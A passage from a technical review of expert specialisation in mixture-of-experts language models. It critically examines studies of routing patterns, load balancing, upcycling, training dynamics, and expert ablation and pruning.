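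Tang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Hidden Collaboration within Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*, searched for groups that span several layers. They gave 2,812 exam questions to Microsoft's Phi-MoE and added up each expert's routing weight over each question. This produced a matrix $X$ with a row for every expert and a column for every question, which they approximated as

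$$X \approx DR.$$

Each column of $D$ is a group of experts, and $R$ records how strongly each question uses each group. In a check against an exhaustive count of expert pairs and triplets, 60% of the groups matched the most frequent tenth. This confirms that the method finds common combinations, but frequently used experts would form common combinations whatever their function. Summing over a whole question also discards which experts ran on the same token. Labels such as "Mathematical calculation" and "Key verbs" came from inspecting the words each group processed.

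In *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, Avinash (2026) recorded how often OLMoE used each expert on 80 prompts about code, mathematics, stories and facts. The average similarity in expert use was 0.84 between prompts in the same category and 0.62 between prompts in different categories, with simulated random routing in between. A classifier using only these frequencies identified the category of 92.5% of held-out prompts, compared with 25% for guessing. Routing in this model evidently depends on the type of task. However, the classifier weighs each expert separately, so its success does not require combinations of experts to be meaningful, and the prompts' vocabulary might have identified their categories just as well.

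Tsao, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Is MoE Routing a Huffman Code?*, recorded all the experts a model used in each step of a written solution to a mathematics problem. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, steps with the same operation, such as multiplying or dividing, shared more experts than steps with different operations, with p-values of $10^{-163}$ or less. These p-values do not measure the size of the difference, because with enough pairs of steps even a slight difference can produce values this small.

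Tsao and colleagues also propose a law that rarer operations use more experts. Their evidence is a perfect rank correlation across four types of step in two models. But four items fall into any given order by chance one time in 24, and a third model showed the opposite trend until they disabled some of its experts.

Tian and colleagues ran the most careful test of combinations and found that the experts selected for a token suit it individually but gain no extra advantage from being together. Judged by the experts' inputs alone, the set therefore has no function of its own. How much a lower-ranked selected expert seemed to add depended on the baseline. Compared with an expert from a different set of similarly used experts, it seemed to add less in all 39 cases, because the real higher-ranked experts had already covered most of what it could contribute. When the researchers kept those higher-ranked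 experts fixed and replaced only the lower-ranked one, the selected expert added more than its replacement in all 39.

### Paths across layers

In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Charles Ye, Bo Yuan and Lee Sharkey argue that the natural unit to interpret is a token's path through the layers. Routers in successive layers read different parts of the hidden state. The part each router reads predicted the top-ranked expert in its own layer about 99% of the time, but in the next layer only about 35% of the time. If each layer sorts tokens by a different criterion, several coarse choices could together identify a precise category. But guessing among 32 to 128 evenly used experts would be right only 1–3% of the time, far below 35%, so successive choices overlap more than the argument suggests.

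A token's path through layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b is the sequence of top-ranked experts, one per layer. In a sample of about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish, tokens with the same path often had related meanings. One path included English and Chinese words for exhibitions, and another included "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish "grasa" (fat).

These examples are appealing because the words look nothing alike, but Ye and colleagues report no comparison with shuffled or random paths. With about 35 trillion possible nine-step paths ($32^9$), tokens that share one must have had fairly similar hidden states in all nine layers, and randomly chosen routers might group them just as coherently. Running the same hidden states through random routers would show whether the learned routers group tokens more coherently.

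*Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues, 2026) traces each token's path through its top-ranked expert in every layer of a model with 24 layers and 16 experts per layer. The paths it illustrates specialised in punctuation, people's names, verbs such as "said", or expressions of time. The paper also reports that tokens cluster into a small fraction of the roughly $10^{29}$ possible paths, but the fraction had to be small because the sample of about 7 million tokens could follow at most about 7 million paths.

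Their entropy figure suggests that the clustering was weak. Entropy here is the average number of bits needed to specify a token's path, and they estimated it at 22.20. If every token in the sample had its own path, an estimate from simple counts would be $\log_2(7{,}000{,}000) \approx 22.7$. A result this close to that maximum would mean that at least roughly half the tokens followed a path that no other token in the sample used. The word lists describe the common paths and leave out much of what the model does.

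Gu and colleagues also trained models in which several layers share one router, which makes paths more consistent. They identified the most frequent paths after 1.25% of training and allowed only those from then on. With 500 paths, the model averaged 48.9% on standard benchmarks, about the same as the 48.7% without the restriction. With ten paths, it scored 46.2%. A person could label 500 paths, so a design like this might make paths a practical unit of interpretation if they have recognisable meanings.

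Paths carry a lot of information. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) identified tokens from the four experts selected in each of gpt-oss-20b's 24 layers. A small network given the selections for a single token identified the token 63.1% of the time, and a larger one given the selections for 32 consecutive tokens identified 91.2%. They tested both on 10 million new tokens, so chance patterns in the training text cannot explain the results. The single-token figure is the better guide to what one path contains, since the larger network could also use context from the surrounding tokens.

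This seems to conflict with the finding by Ye and colleagues that routing mostly leaves out token identity. The results probably differ because the studies recorded different layers and numbers of experts. Ye and colleagues collected their paths from the middle layers, where they found token identity least available to routers, and kept only one expert per layer. Recording four experts in every layer gives much more information, and identifying one of the model's 201,088 vocabulary entries takes fewer than 18 bits. Whether a path seems to represent a word or a meaning therefore depends on how much of it a researcher records.

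Any comparison between units also has to account for how many of each there are. gpt-oss-20b has 768 experts, about 2.2 million expert neurons, and far more possible paths. Narrower units tend to look more consistent because each covers fewer tokens, and a path that only one token follows is perfectly consistent but explains only that token. A fair test would allow the same total length of description for neurons, experts and paths, then measure how well each set of descriptions predicts the model's behaviour on new text.

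## How training choices change specialisation

Studies that interpret the same unit can still reach different conclusions because they examine models trained in different ways. Developers choose how many texts to balance the load over, whether to start from an existing dense model, and whether to reward specialisation directly. If these choices affect how experts specialise, two studies could both be correct when one finds specialisation by subject and the other does not.

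### Balancing over small and large batches

The balancing loss penalises uneven use of experts within a batch, so its effect depends on which tokens make up the batch. Large models train on many chips at once, and each chip processes only a few texts at a time. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, point out that most open-source training software calculates the loss separately for each of these small batches and then averages the results. With $M$ small batches, the loss is

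$$L_{\text{small}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i^{(j)} P_i^{(j)}, \qquad \text{rather than} \qquad L_{\text{global}} = N\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar{f}_i \bar{P}_i,$$

where $\bar{f}_i$ and $\bar{P}_i$ are averages over all the small batches together.

Suppose a model has four experts and runs one per token. There are four small batches, one each of code, law, medicine and fiction. The table shows the loss before scaling for three routers, assuming that each router's average softmax value for an expert equals the share of tokens it sends there.

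| How the router treats each subject | Code batch alone | All four batches together |
|---|---|---|
| Sends all of it to that subject's own expert | 4 | 1 |
| Sends 70% to its own expert and 10% to each other | 2.08 | 1 |
| Spreads it evenly over the experts | 1 | 1 |

Balancing over small batches therefore penalises dividing work by subject, but balancing over the global batch does not. Neither penalises dividing it by word form. If punctuation, function words, nouns and everything else each made up a quarter of every text, a router could assign each group its own expert and the loss would be 1 in both columns. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why studies of Mixtral and OpenMoE found patterns for tokens but not for domains. They infer this from how common training software works and did not retrain those models.

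Their remedy is to share the counts $f_i$ between chips before calculating the loss, which means sending only one number per expert. They trained models of three sizes with both methods:

| Total parameters | Training tokens | Texts balanced together | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | 4 → 512 | 8.167 → 8.038 | 41.6% → 43.5% |
| 3.4 billion | 400 billion | 4 → 512 | 7.347 → 7.198 | 49.0% → 49.8% |
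| 15 billion | 400 billion | 16 → 512 | 5.778 → 5.603 | 60.0% → 60.8% |
| 43 billion | 120 billion | 8 → 128 | 5.862 → 5.779 | 55.0% → 57.3% |

Most of the improvement had appeared by 128 texts. Weakening the small-batch penalty to an eighth of its strength barely helped, with a perplexity of 8.159 in the first setting. Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the gain came from the variety of the tokens or from their number. They calculated the counts from a random sample of the global batch, no larger than a small batch. Perplexity was 8.041, almost as good as with the full global batch, so variety accounts for nearly all of the gain.

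Routing also changed with the balancing method. With small-batch balancing, no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15 on code, mathematics or English literature. With global balancing, many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. Three kinds of Chinese text shared many experts, which hardly overlapped with those used for code.

This is good evidence that the scope of balancing affects how strongly routing differs between domains. DeepSeek's researchers found the same when they compared balancing per sequence with balancing per batch. The evidence doesn't show that the experts specialise in subjects, because global balancing also allows an expert for digits to run very often on mathematics, provided that it runs less on novels. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis rests mainly on selection frequencies, without more rigorous validation.

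### Why balancing might hide the subject from the router

In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for this effect. They describe the hidden state of token $t$ as

$$x_t = \mu + \xi_t,$$

where $\mu$ is the part that all tokens in the batch share and the $\xi_t$ are independent differences that average to zero. In place of the usual balancing loss, they use the squared distance between the experts' average softmax values and an even split. Their Proposition 2 states that a router that comes close to minimising this loss must satisfy

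$$W_r\,\mu \approx c\,\mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. In other words, the shared part adds the same amount $c$ to every expert's score. Since an equal addition changes neither the softmax nor the selection, the router in effect ignores whatever the hidden states have in common.

The proof assumes that all scores are small, which makes the softmax roughly linear. An expert whose score is $\delta$ above the mean then gets a softmax value of about $(1+\delta)/N$. The differences $\xi_t$ cancel in the average, leaving only the effect of $\mu$. If $\mu$ adds 0.2, −0.1, −0.1 and 0 to the scores of four experts, their average softmax values are about 0.30, 0.225, 0.225 and 0.25. The loss reaches zero only if $\mu$ adds the same amount to all four scores.

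In a batch of code, $\mu$ includes whatever marks the text as code, so the router learns to ignore it. In a varied batch, $\mu$ contains only what all text has in common, which the router can ignore without losing information about the subject. Wang and colleagues add that the shared part changes from one small batch to the next, which could keep the router from settling on informative directions.

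Proposition 2 leaves out the main task of predicting text. A real router also has to help with prediction, so Wang and colleagues expect its response to shared directions to weaken but not disappear. The small-score assumption also fits poorly when a router strongly prefers some experts.

They looked for the effect in trained models. In gpt-oss-20b, which they list as trained with a balancing loss, hidden states became more alike in deeper layers, but router scores did not after layer 11, and the router responded little to the direction the hidden states shared. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, also trained with a balancing loss, showed similar suppression, but Trinity-Mini and Moonlight, which use no auxiliary loss, did not.

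The contrast fits the proposition, but the models also differ in their optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The two with a balancing loss used AdamW, and the two without it used Muon. In Trinity-Mini, hidden states did not become more alike with depth, so there was less similarity for the router to suppress. Training two models with the same optimiser but different balancing methods would separate these explanations.

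The proposition also can't explain one of Qiu and colleagues' results. Small batches did even more harm with the bias method, which adjusts a separate bias for each expert instead of penalising the router. Perplexity was 8.521 with small batches and 8.080 with the global batch. Without a penalty on its weights, the router is under no direct pressure to ignore shared directions, so small-batch balancing must also do harm in some other way.

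### Mixed topics or no topics

Lasy and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same observation. They argue that when small-batch balancing spreads one subject over many experts, each expert receives parts of many subjects, which would help to explain the unrelated topics they found.

They give OLMoE's batch of 4 million tokens, less than a millionth of its training data, as an example of a small batch. But the share of the training data is the wrong measure. Four million tokens hold about 1,000 texts of 4,000 tokens each, far more than the 128 texts at which Qiu and colleagues had already seen most of the benefit. The argument applies to OLMoE only if its developers calculated the loss over much smaller groups of texts. The batch size for gpt-oss-20b is not public.

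Both accounts predict that small-batch balancing weakens the link between experts and broad subjects, but they differ on what replaces it. For example, two experts might handle two kinds of token, brackets and names, which are equally common in code and in legal text. If routing doesn't depend on subject, one expert receives all the brackets and the other all the names. If experts each handle a mix of subjects, one might receive brackets from code and names from legal text, while the other receives the rest. Both arrangements use the experts evenly in every batch.

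A linear router can't produce the mixed arrangement from separate directions for the subject and the kind of token. An earlier layer would need to have encoded a narrower feature, such as "bracket in code", as its own direction. SAE latents suggest that models do encode many narrow features, so both arrangements are possible and a model could combine them.

Small-batch balancing may lead the router to ignore a text's subject, or to assign unrelated topics to each expert. Counting an expert's topics would not distinguish these possibilities, because an expert that handles brackets also receives tokens from texts on every subject. A better test would be to train two models that differ only in the scope of balancing, then check whether the same kind of token goes to the same experts in different subjects. Small-batch balancing should make this more common if the router ignores the subject, but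 not if it assigns unrelated topics to each expert.

### Starting from a dense model

Developers can also build an MoE model from a dense one. *Sparse Upcycling* (2022) initialises every expert in a layer as a copy of the dense model's feed-forward network and gives the router random weights. At first the experts produce identical outputs, so it doesn't matter which of them process a token. They can specialise only as training on different tokens makes their weights differ.

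Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that Mixtral's developers had started from Mistral 7B, their earlier dense model. They suggested that this was why Mixtral showed weak domain specialisation, since experts with the same starting point may not become different enough during training.

The weights support the first part of this explanation. Lo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*, compared weight matrices entry by entry. The cosine similarity was mostly 0.2 to 0.4 between two Mixtral experts and about 0.6 between an expert and the corresponding network in Mistral 7B. For DeepSeekMoE and Grok-1, both trained from scratch, the similarity between experts was close to zero. The neurons in Mixtral's experts were also in much the same order, which would be very unlikely if the experts had started from separate random weights.

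The similarities are consistent with each expert being a copy of Mistral 7B's network with independent changes. In that case, a similarity of 0.6 with the original would imply about $0.6^2 = 0.36$ between two experts, which is within the observed range.

Mistral does not appear to have confirmed this. In the release announcement, the Mistral AI team wrote only that it trained experts and routers simultaneously on data from the open web, which is compatible with either starting point. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, DaehanKim asked the company about it in *did Mixtral start from Mistral or from-scratch?*, but the thread shows no reply from Mistral. By contrast, Mistral AI's *Mistral 3* describes a later MoE model, Mistral Large 3, as "trained from scratch".

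Mixtral's weak specialisation may have causes other than copying, even if its experts did begin as copies. It has only eight large experts per layer, and its developers may have balanced the load across experts over small batches. Grok-1 also has eight large experts. Lo and colleagues found that these gave very similar outputs on a short test phrase, although their weights were unrelated. They suspect that such large experts each learn a bit of everything. The neurons of MoE-X represented chess positions more accurately when its experts started from a trained dense model, so copying need not harm other kinds of specialisation.

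### Rewarding different routing for different domains

A balancing loss leaves open how the experts divide the work. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models*, added a second loss that favours a division by domain. They label every training text with a domain $d$ and average the router's softmax values over all of that domain's text in the batch, which gives a distribution $\bar{p}_d$ over the experts. For each pair of domains, the loss is

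$$-\log\big(D_{\text{JS}}(\bar{p}_d, \bar{p}_e) + \epsilon\big),$$

where $D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The total is an average over all pairs.

Suppose a router gives four experts average values of (0.3, 0.2, 0.25, 0.25) on code and (0.2, 0.3, 0.25, 0.25) on law. The divergence between the two sets is 0.010, using natural logarithms, and the loss is 4.6. If the values were (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) on code and (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) on law, the divergence would be 0.253 and the loss 1.4.

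They trained models on 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese and mathematical text. One version used these three sources as labels, and another used 49 labels: 24 English topics, 24 Chinese topics and mathematics. The table shows average scores on seven multiple-choice tests.

| Total parameters | Standard training | 3 labels | 49 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 34.13% | 33.98% | 34.91% |
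| 8 billion | 35.10% | 35.54% | 35.77% |
| 15 billion | 35.59% | 36.34% | 36.65% |

The gains are small, and random guessing would score about 25%. Half of the largest model's improvement with 49 labels comes from one test, ARC-Challenge. But the new loss also reduced text-prediction error and slowed training by only about 2%, so the extra specialisation evidently did no harm at this scale.

Routing differed more between domains in the models trained with the new loss, but the loss directly rewards this. For a more independent check, Li and colleagues shuffled the rows of one layer's router, which sent tokens to the wrong experts. Perplexity generally rose more in the models trained with the new loss, especially in layer 4 with 49 labels. Their experts were therefore harder to interchange, but this would also be true of experts that handled different kinds of punctuation.

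The labels also shape what the experts learn. With 49 labels, the loss rewards using different experts for the same topic in English and Chinese. Bandarkar and colleagues found that models understood a language better when its routing in the middle layers resembled that of English. Training with one label per topic across both languages would show whether separating the languages helps or hurts.

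### When specialisation forms

Training choices matter most if they act before routing settles. To measure this, Muennighoff and colleagues defined router saturation as the average share of a token's experts at step $t$ that are still its experts at the end of pre-training:

$$\text{saturation}(t) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{x} \frac{|\mathcal{T}_t(x) \cap \mathcal{T}_{\text{final}}(x)|}{k},$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $\mathcal{T}_t(x)$ is the set of experts selected for token $x$. In OLMoE-1B-7B, chance would give 12.5%. Saturation reached up to about 60% after only 1% of pre-training, or 20 billion tokens, and up to about 80% after 40%. Later layers settled earlier, and the first layer was by far the slowest. *FLAME-MoE* had a similar result, with a sharp early rise and more than 70% agreement in most layers by the middle of training.

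Much of the routing thus forms very early, but at 60%, about three of a token's eight experts will still change. Ahrac and colleagues also found that the link between router scores and activity inside OLMoE's experts weakened after 20,000 steps, though it stayed positive.

Qiu and colleagues tested how firmly early routing persists by changing the scope of balancing partway through a run of 100,000 steps:

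| Texts balanced together | Step of the change | Final perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | – | 7.383 |
| 2, then 512 | 50,000 | 7.322 |
| 2, then 512 | 10,000 | 7.283 |
| 512 throughout | – | 7.199 |
| 512, then 2 | 50,000 | 7.373 |

Switching to global balancing, a looser constraint, after a tenth of the run brought only 54% of the full benefit, which suggests that early routing is hard to undo by relaxing the constraint. A tighter constraint can still disrupt it, since switching away from global balancing wiped out almost all of the benefit, even halfway through the run.

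Neurons' roles take longer to settle than routing does. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou and colleagues ranked neurons by how much they contributed on each kind of text, then compared the rankings at successive checkpoints. During pre-training, the median correlation was 0.939 for OLMoE and 0.842 for OpenMoE. When they ranked whole experts by the sum of their neurons' scores, it was 0.990 for OLMoE and 0.916 for OpenMoE. The changes between checkpoints added up, so the correlation between the first and last neuron rankings was only 0.337 for OLMoE and 0.450 for OpenMoE.

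Sums over many neurons are steadier than single neurons, so part of the gap between the two levels is automatic. However, neuron rankings changed substantially between many checkpoints where no more than 5% of the routing load had moved. The largest changes in OLMoE mostly went in the same direction on new text, so they were not just noise.

In post-training, which turns a model that continues text into one that follows instructions, the median correlations for neurons between checkpoints were 0.997 to 0.998. These figures are only roughly comparable with those from pre-training, because the checkpoints are not separated by equal amounts of training. The medians are high because most steps changed the neurons very little. The exception was the first step, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, where the correlation was 0.972 for OLMoE and 0.853 for Instella, another open family of models.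 Instella's neurons changed about as much in that step as OpenMoE's did between two typical pre-training checkpoints.

OLMoE's routing also barely changed during fine-tuning. Muennighoff and colleagues switched off the balancing loss at this stage, yet its measured value on the fine-tuning data fell only from 12.22 to 12.16.

By the time OLMoE had processed 20 billion tokens, the neurons that mattered most already overlapped far more within a domain than between domains. This pattern continued, but pre-training kept changing which neurons mattered most for each domain, and their final ranking appeared much later.

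## What happens when experts are removed or altered

Most evidence about specialisation comes from records of which experts run on which text, which show only correlations. An expert that often runs on medical text may still contribute little to medical answers. Removing the expert and retesting the model can show whether it matters, if the test includes the right comparisons.

Removing an expert supports the claim that it specialises in an ability only if that ability declines clearly more than it does when other experts that run equally often are removed, and if other abilities decline much less. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* blocked random experts as a control, but this was a poor comparison because those experts seldom ran. The trigger-and-target test in *The Expert Strikes Back* did not remove any experts.

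The effect of removing an expert also depends on the method. In a layer with four experts, router scores of 1, 2, −1 and 0, and $k = 2$, the normal output is $0.73\,E_2(x) + 0.27\,E_1(x)$. Replacing expert 1's output with zero leaves $0.73\,E_2(x)$, which measures what the expert was contributing. Masking expert 1 in the router lets expert 4 take its place, and the output becomes $0.88\,E_2(x) + 0.12\,E_4(x)$. This measures how well the model performs without expert 1.

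### Routing statistics and the damage to single tokens

Developers who want a smaller model often rank experts by a statistic from the routing record and delete the lowest-ranked ones. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested whether four such statistics predict which expert matters for a given token: how often an expert runs, its average routing weight when it runs, the average size of its activations, and how much that size varies. They tested each statistic in five layers of each of three models, OLMoE-1B-7B, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for a total of 60 tests.

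Each test used 200 token positions from Wikipedia text. At each position, the researchers zeroed the active expert that the statistic ranked highest, then separately zeroed the one it ranked lowest, and compared the two increases in loss. The loss, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token. An increase of 0.69 nats means the probability has halved.

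Removing the higher-ranked expert did not reliably do more harm in any of the 60 tests. Cohen's $d$, the average difference divided by its standard deviation, stayed below 0.23 throughout, and its sign varied from layer to layer. If the differences followed a normal distribution, a $d$ of 0.23 would mean that the higher-ranked expert mattered more at about 59% of positions.

One other signal survived when Engmann and colleagues ranked the experts by routing weight on the token itself, rather than by an average over many tokens. The top-ranked expert in OLMoE's last layer mattered more than the lowest-ranked one ($d = 0.231$, $p = 0.0013$). This result is less secure than it looks, because it doesn't meet the standard they set for the 60 tests. For those, they also required a significant Wilcoxon test, which is less sensitive to a few extreme values, and they dismissed one result with a $d$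 of 0.222 because its Wilcoxon $p$-value was 0.036. The surviving signal had a Wilcoxon $p$-value of 0.019, which also misses its corrected threshold of 0.01.

They then removed up to seven of OLMoE's eight active experts in a single layer, starting with those that had the highest routing weights. In the five layers they tested between 0 and 9, removing seven raised the average loss by at most 0.083 nats, or about 9% higher perplexity. In the last layer, the increase was 0.431 nats.

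The loss on a few tokens rose much more than these averages suggest. The median increase was below 0.02 nats in every layer tested. At the 95th percentile, the increase was up to 0.709 nats in the earlier layers, which halves the probability of the correct token, and 2.633 nats in the last layer, which divides it by 14. Removing or altering an expert that matters only for rare tokens could have this kind of effect while barely changing the average.

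Engmann and colleagues conclude that deleting experts often works because early layers are so redundant that almost any selection looks harmless. Their main test can't establish this, because it compares two experts only on tokens that use both. If removing either expert raises the loss by 0.01 nats on each token it processes, but one processes 20% of tokens and the other 2%, removing the more frequently used expert does ten times as much damage overall. The test would show no difference between them. A statistic that can't predict damage to a given token can therefore still be a good guide to which experts to delete.

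### Six expert families in Command A+

Before removing any experts from Command A+, Salomone and colleagues registered six families of experts and the kind of text that each should matter for: Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general reasoning. Each family contained the 16 experts with the highest lift, a measure of how strongly the router favours an expert on that text. They then masked one family at a time and measured the loss on every kind of text.

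A family of experts had to meet two conditions to count as a module. First, removing it had to raise the loss on its own text to more than two standard deviations above the mean increase from removing about ten random sets of 16 experts. Second, the effect on any other language, or on any other ability for the three ability families, could be at most a third of the effect on its own text.

A stricter version of the rule used 95% confidence intervals to allow for sampling error. It compared the upper end of the interval for the largest other effect with a third of the lower end of the interval for the family's own effect. For Arabic, the lower end was 1.73 nats, so the limit was 0.58 nats.

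The table shows the main results, in nats. The loss was on Wikipedia text for languages and on correct solutions or answers for abilities.

| Family removed | Effect on own text | Bar set by random sets | Largest other effect | Ratio | One-third rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | 0.24 | passes | passes |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 0.33 | passes | fails |
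| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | 0.59 | fails | fails |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | 0.22 | passes | fails |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | 0.35 | fails | fails |
| General | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | – | fails | fails |

Only the Arabic family passed the strict rule. Removing that family raised the model's perplexity on Arabic from 8.2 to 49, while the loss on other languages rose by at most 0.43 nats. Salomone and colleagues suggest that the router can separate Arabic easily because of its distinct script and vocabulary. But the Chinese family failed the rule even though Chinese also has its own script.

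A family that fails the strict rule may still be selective. The mathematics family had a slightly lower ratio than the Arabic one, but the mathematics effects were so small that sampling error could have changed whether the family passed.

The one-third rule also doesn't correct for general damage. Removing any 16 of a layer's 128 routed experts does some harm, because that is an eighth of them. If removing a random set raised the loss on English by 0.3 nats, a family whose removal raised the loss on Chinese by 0.63 nats would almost certainly fail, because its limit on English would be 0.21 nats. Subtracting the average effect of random sets from both increases would be fairer to families with moderate effects.

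### How the verdict depends on the measurement

Salomone and colleagues repeated the tests with other texts and measures, and several verdicts changed:

| Family | Measure | Own effect | Largest other effect | One-third rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Loss on Wikipedia text | +1.29 nats | +0.43 nats (Arabic) | passes by 0.002 |
| Mathematics | Loss on solutions | +0.37 nats | +0.08 nats (general) | passes |
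| Mathematics | Accuracy | −16 points | −11 points (general) | fails |
| Code | Loss on solutions | +0.49 nats | +0.17 nats (mathematics) | fails by 0.009 |
| Code | Loss on problem statements | +1.29 nats | +0.62 nats (mathematics) | fails |
| Code | Accuracy | no change | – | no effect to test |

The Spanish family of experts looked clearly selective on FLoRes-200, a collection of passages translated into many languages. On Wikipedia text, the family only just passed, because removing it also harmed Arabic. The main tests used a version of the model with weights rounded to four bits. At higher precision, the Spanish family missed the limit by 0.015, while the Arabic result hardly changed. The Spanish and Arabic families share two of their 16 experts, which might explain the harm to Arabic, but Salomone and colleagues did not test this.

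For mathematics, they think the accuracy test measures reasoning that mathematical and general questions share, while the loss on a short written answer does not. This is plausible, but the accuracy results rest on very few questions. The 16-point fall is four of 25 mathematics problems, and the 11-point fall is about nine of 80 general questions. Likewise, 60 programming problems are too few to show that the code family is dispensable. The loss on problem statements shows that the model uses those experts when it reads code, but not that it needs them to write code.

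The study's conclusions are also limited to one main model. Salomone and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B as a positive control, but they report only that its language and task experts overlap little, which tests the routing analysis and not the removal test. They had no negative control, meaning a group known not to be a module, so it is unclear how often the test would wrongly identify such a group as one. As in their test of widely used experts, they also seem to have masked the same expert numbers in every layer, which could make real specialists look less selective than they are.

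### Raising and lowering routing weights

Changing an expert's routing weight is a milder intervention. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, used it to argue that some experts do have special roles. They distinguish domain experts, which the router favours for one kind of text, from driver experts, which strongly affect the model's predictions. They find driver experts by slightly disturbing the router's scores and measuring how much the predictions change. For domain experts, they use the score

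$$S_i(D) = \big(1 - H_i(D)\big)\,A_i(D),$$

where $A_i(D)$ is how often expert $i$ runs in domain $D$, and $H_i(D)$ is the average of $-p \log p$ for its routing weight $p$.

They then multiplied the router scores of these experts by a factor such as 1.2 or 0.8. On school mathematics problems, accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | Unchanged | Domain experts raised | Domain experts lowered | Driver experts lowered |
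|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 80.1% | 82.1% | 78.1% | 75.2% |
| DeepSeekMoE | 84.6% | 86.8% | 81.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 81.2% | 81.6% | 80.4% | 75.0% |

The results went in the same direction on exam questions and on recognising emotions in dialogue. The experts evidently matter to these tasks, but the results are weak evidence that they specialise. The tables don't compare them with randomly chosen experts or with experts used equally often, and they don't show how adjusting the mathematics experts affects the other tasks.

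The score for domain experts also depends mostly on how often an expert runs. With natural logarithms, $-p \log p$ never exceeds 0.37, so the first factor always lies between 0.63 and 1. An expert that runs often on all text can therefore score highly in every domain. The results may also contain an error. In mathematics, raising the domain experts and raising the driver experts gave accuracies identical to four decimal places in all three models, although lowering the two groups gave different results.

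Athmaram and colleagues used better controls when they promoted the experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B typically uses for words about religion. In a strong version of the intervention, religion words were 3.7 times as likely as when they promoted other experts that run equally often, and 6.6 times as likely as when they promoted experts with equally large outputs. The choice of experts therefore mattered, beyond how often they run or how large their outputs are.

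When the promoted expert had a nominal weight of 0.42, typical of a top-ranked expert, religion words were 3.45 times as likely as normal. The increase was not statistically significant on a second list of religion words, and there was no increase at a weight of 0.125. Promotion shows what an expert can do with more influence, but the model may not need that expert for that purpose.

### Keeping one ability with half the experts

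Pruning, the permanent deletion of parts of a model, seems to provide stronger evidence for specialists. In *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026) ranked the experts in gpt-oss-20b by their total routing weight during translation and deleted the lower half, without further training. The average translation quality score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.942 to 0.930. Three of the five languages in this average were not used to choose the experts.

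Deleting the highest-ranked experts instead did more damage than deleting random ones, so the ranking was informative. But Martin and colleagues tested only translation, and the experts they kept might have been enough for many other tasks too. They describe these as "workhorse" experts, which the router uses often, and contrast them with specialists.

In *Half the Experts, All the Code*, Jha (2026) deleted half of the experts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, choosing those that contributed least when measured mainly on coding text. The score on one programming test was essentially unchanged, while the score on another fell from 77.2% to 72.8%. Perplexity rose by only 2% on code but more than doubled on general conversation, from 5.2 to 12.0.

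This looks like the selective pattern expected if some experts specialise in code. To test this directly, Jha also kept the experts whose contribution on code was largest relative to their contribution on general text. The table shows the share of problems solved in the first programming test with half the experts kept.

| Experts kept | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Gemma 4 26B-A4B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 89.0% | 92.7% |
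| Largest weighted output when they run | 89.6% | 76.2% |
| Largest total routing weight | 87.2% | 89.0% |
| Highest ratio of code to general text | 20.1% | 64.0% |
| Random half (average of three) | 26.8% | 14.2% |

Keeping the experts that favour code worked no better than random selection in Qwen3.6, because it discarded experts that contribute a lot to all kinds of text. In Gemma 4 it worked much better than random selection but still much worse than the best method. If coding ability belonged mainly to the experts that favour code, keeping them should have worked best.

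The results from removing experts at random are also evidence against the claim that almost any choice of experts is harmless. Removing experts from one layer may do little damage, but the choice of experts is crucial when half of them are removed from every layer.

Pruning can look selective even when a model has no separate coding module, as an example with four experts shows. Each number is one expert's contribution to one of two abilities, and an ability works if its contributions total at least 30.

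| Expert | Code | Conversation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| B | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| C | 8 | 20 | 0.4 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 4 |

With all four experts, both abilities work. Keeping only A and B, which contribute most to code, leaves 36 for code and 28 for conversation, so only code still works. Keeping only B and D, which have the highest ratios, leaves 20 for code and 9 for conversation, and both abilities fail. Every expert serves both abilities, and the one that matters most for code is equally important for conversation. Removing D alone would break neither ability, even though D is the closest to a coding specialist.

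Jha found other signs that the damage from pruning is diffuse. When only a quarter of Qwen3.6's experts were kept, the deleted experts had received 1.0 percentage point more of the routing weight on problems the pruned model failed than on problems it solved, a difference that could be due to chance. He also tried to measure each expert's importance by masking random halves of the experts 2,000 times, but estimates from two halves of the data barely agreed. These results fit a general loss of capacity better than the loss of specialists that particular problems needed.

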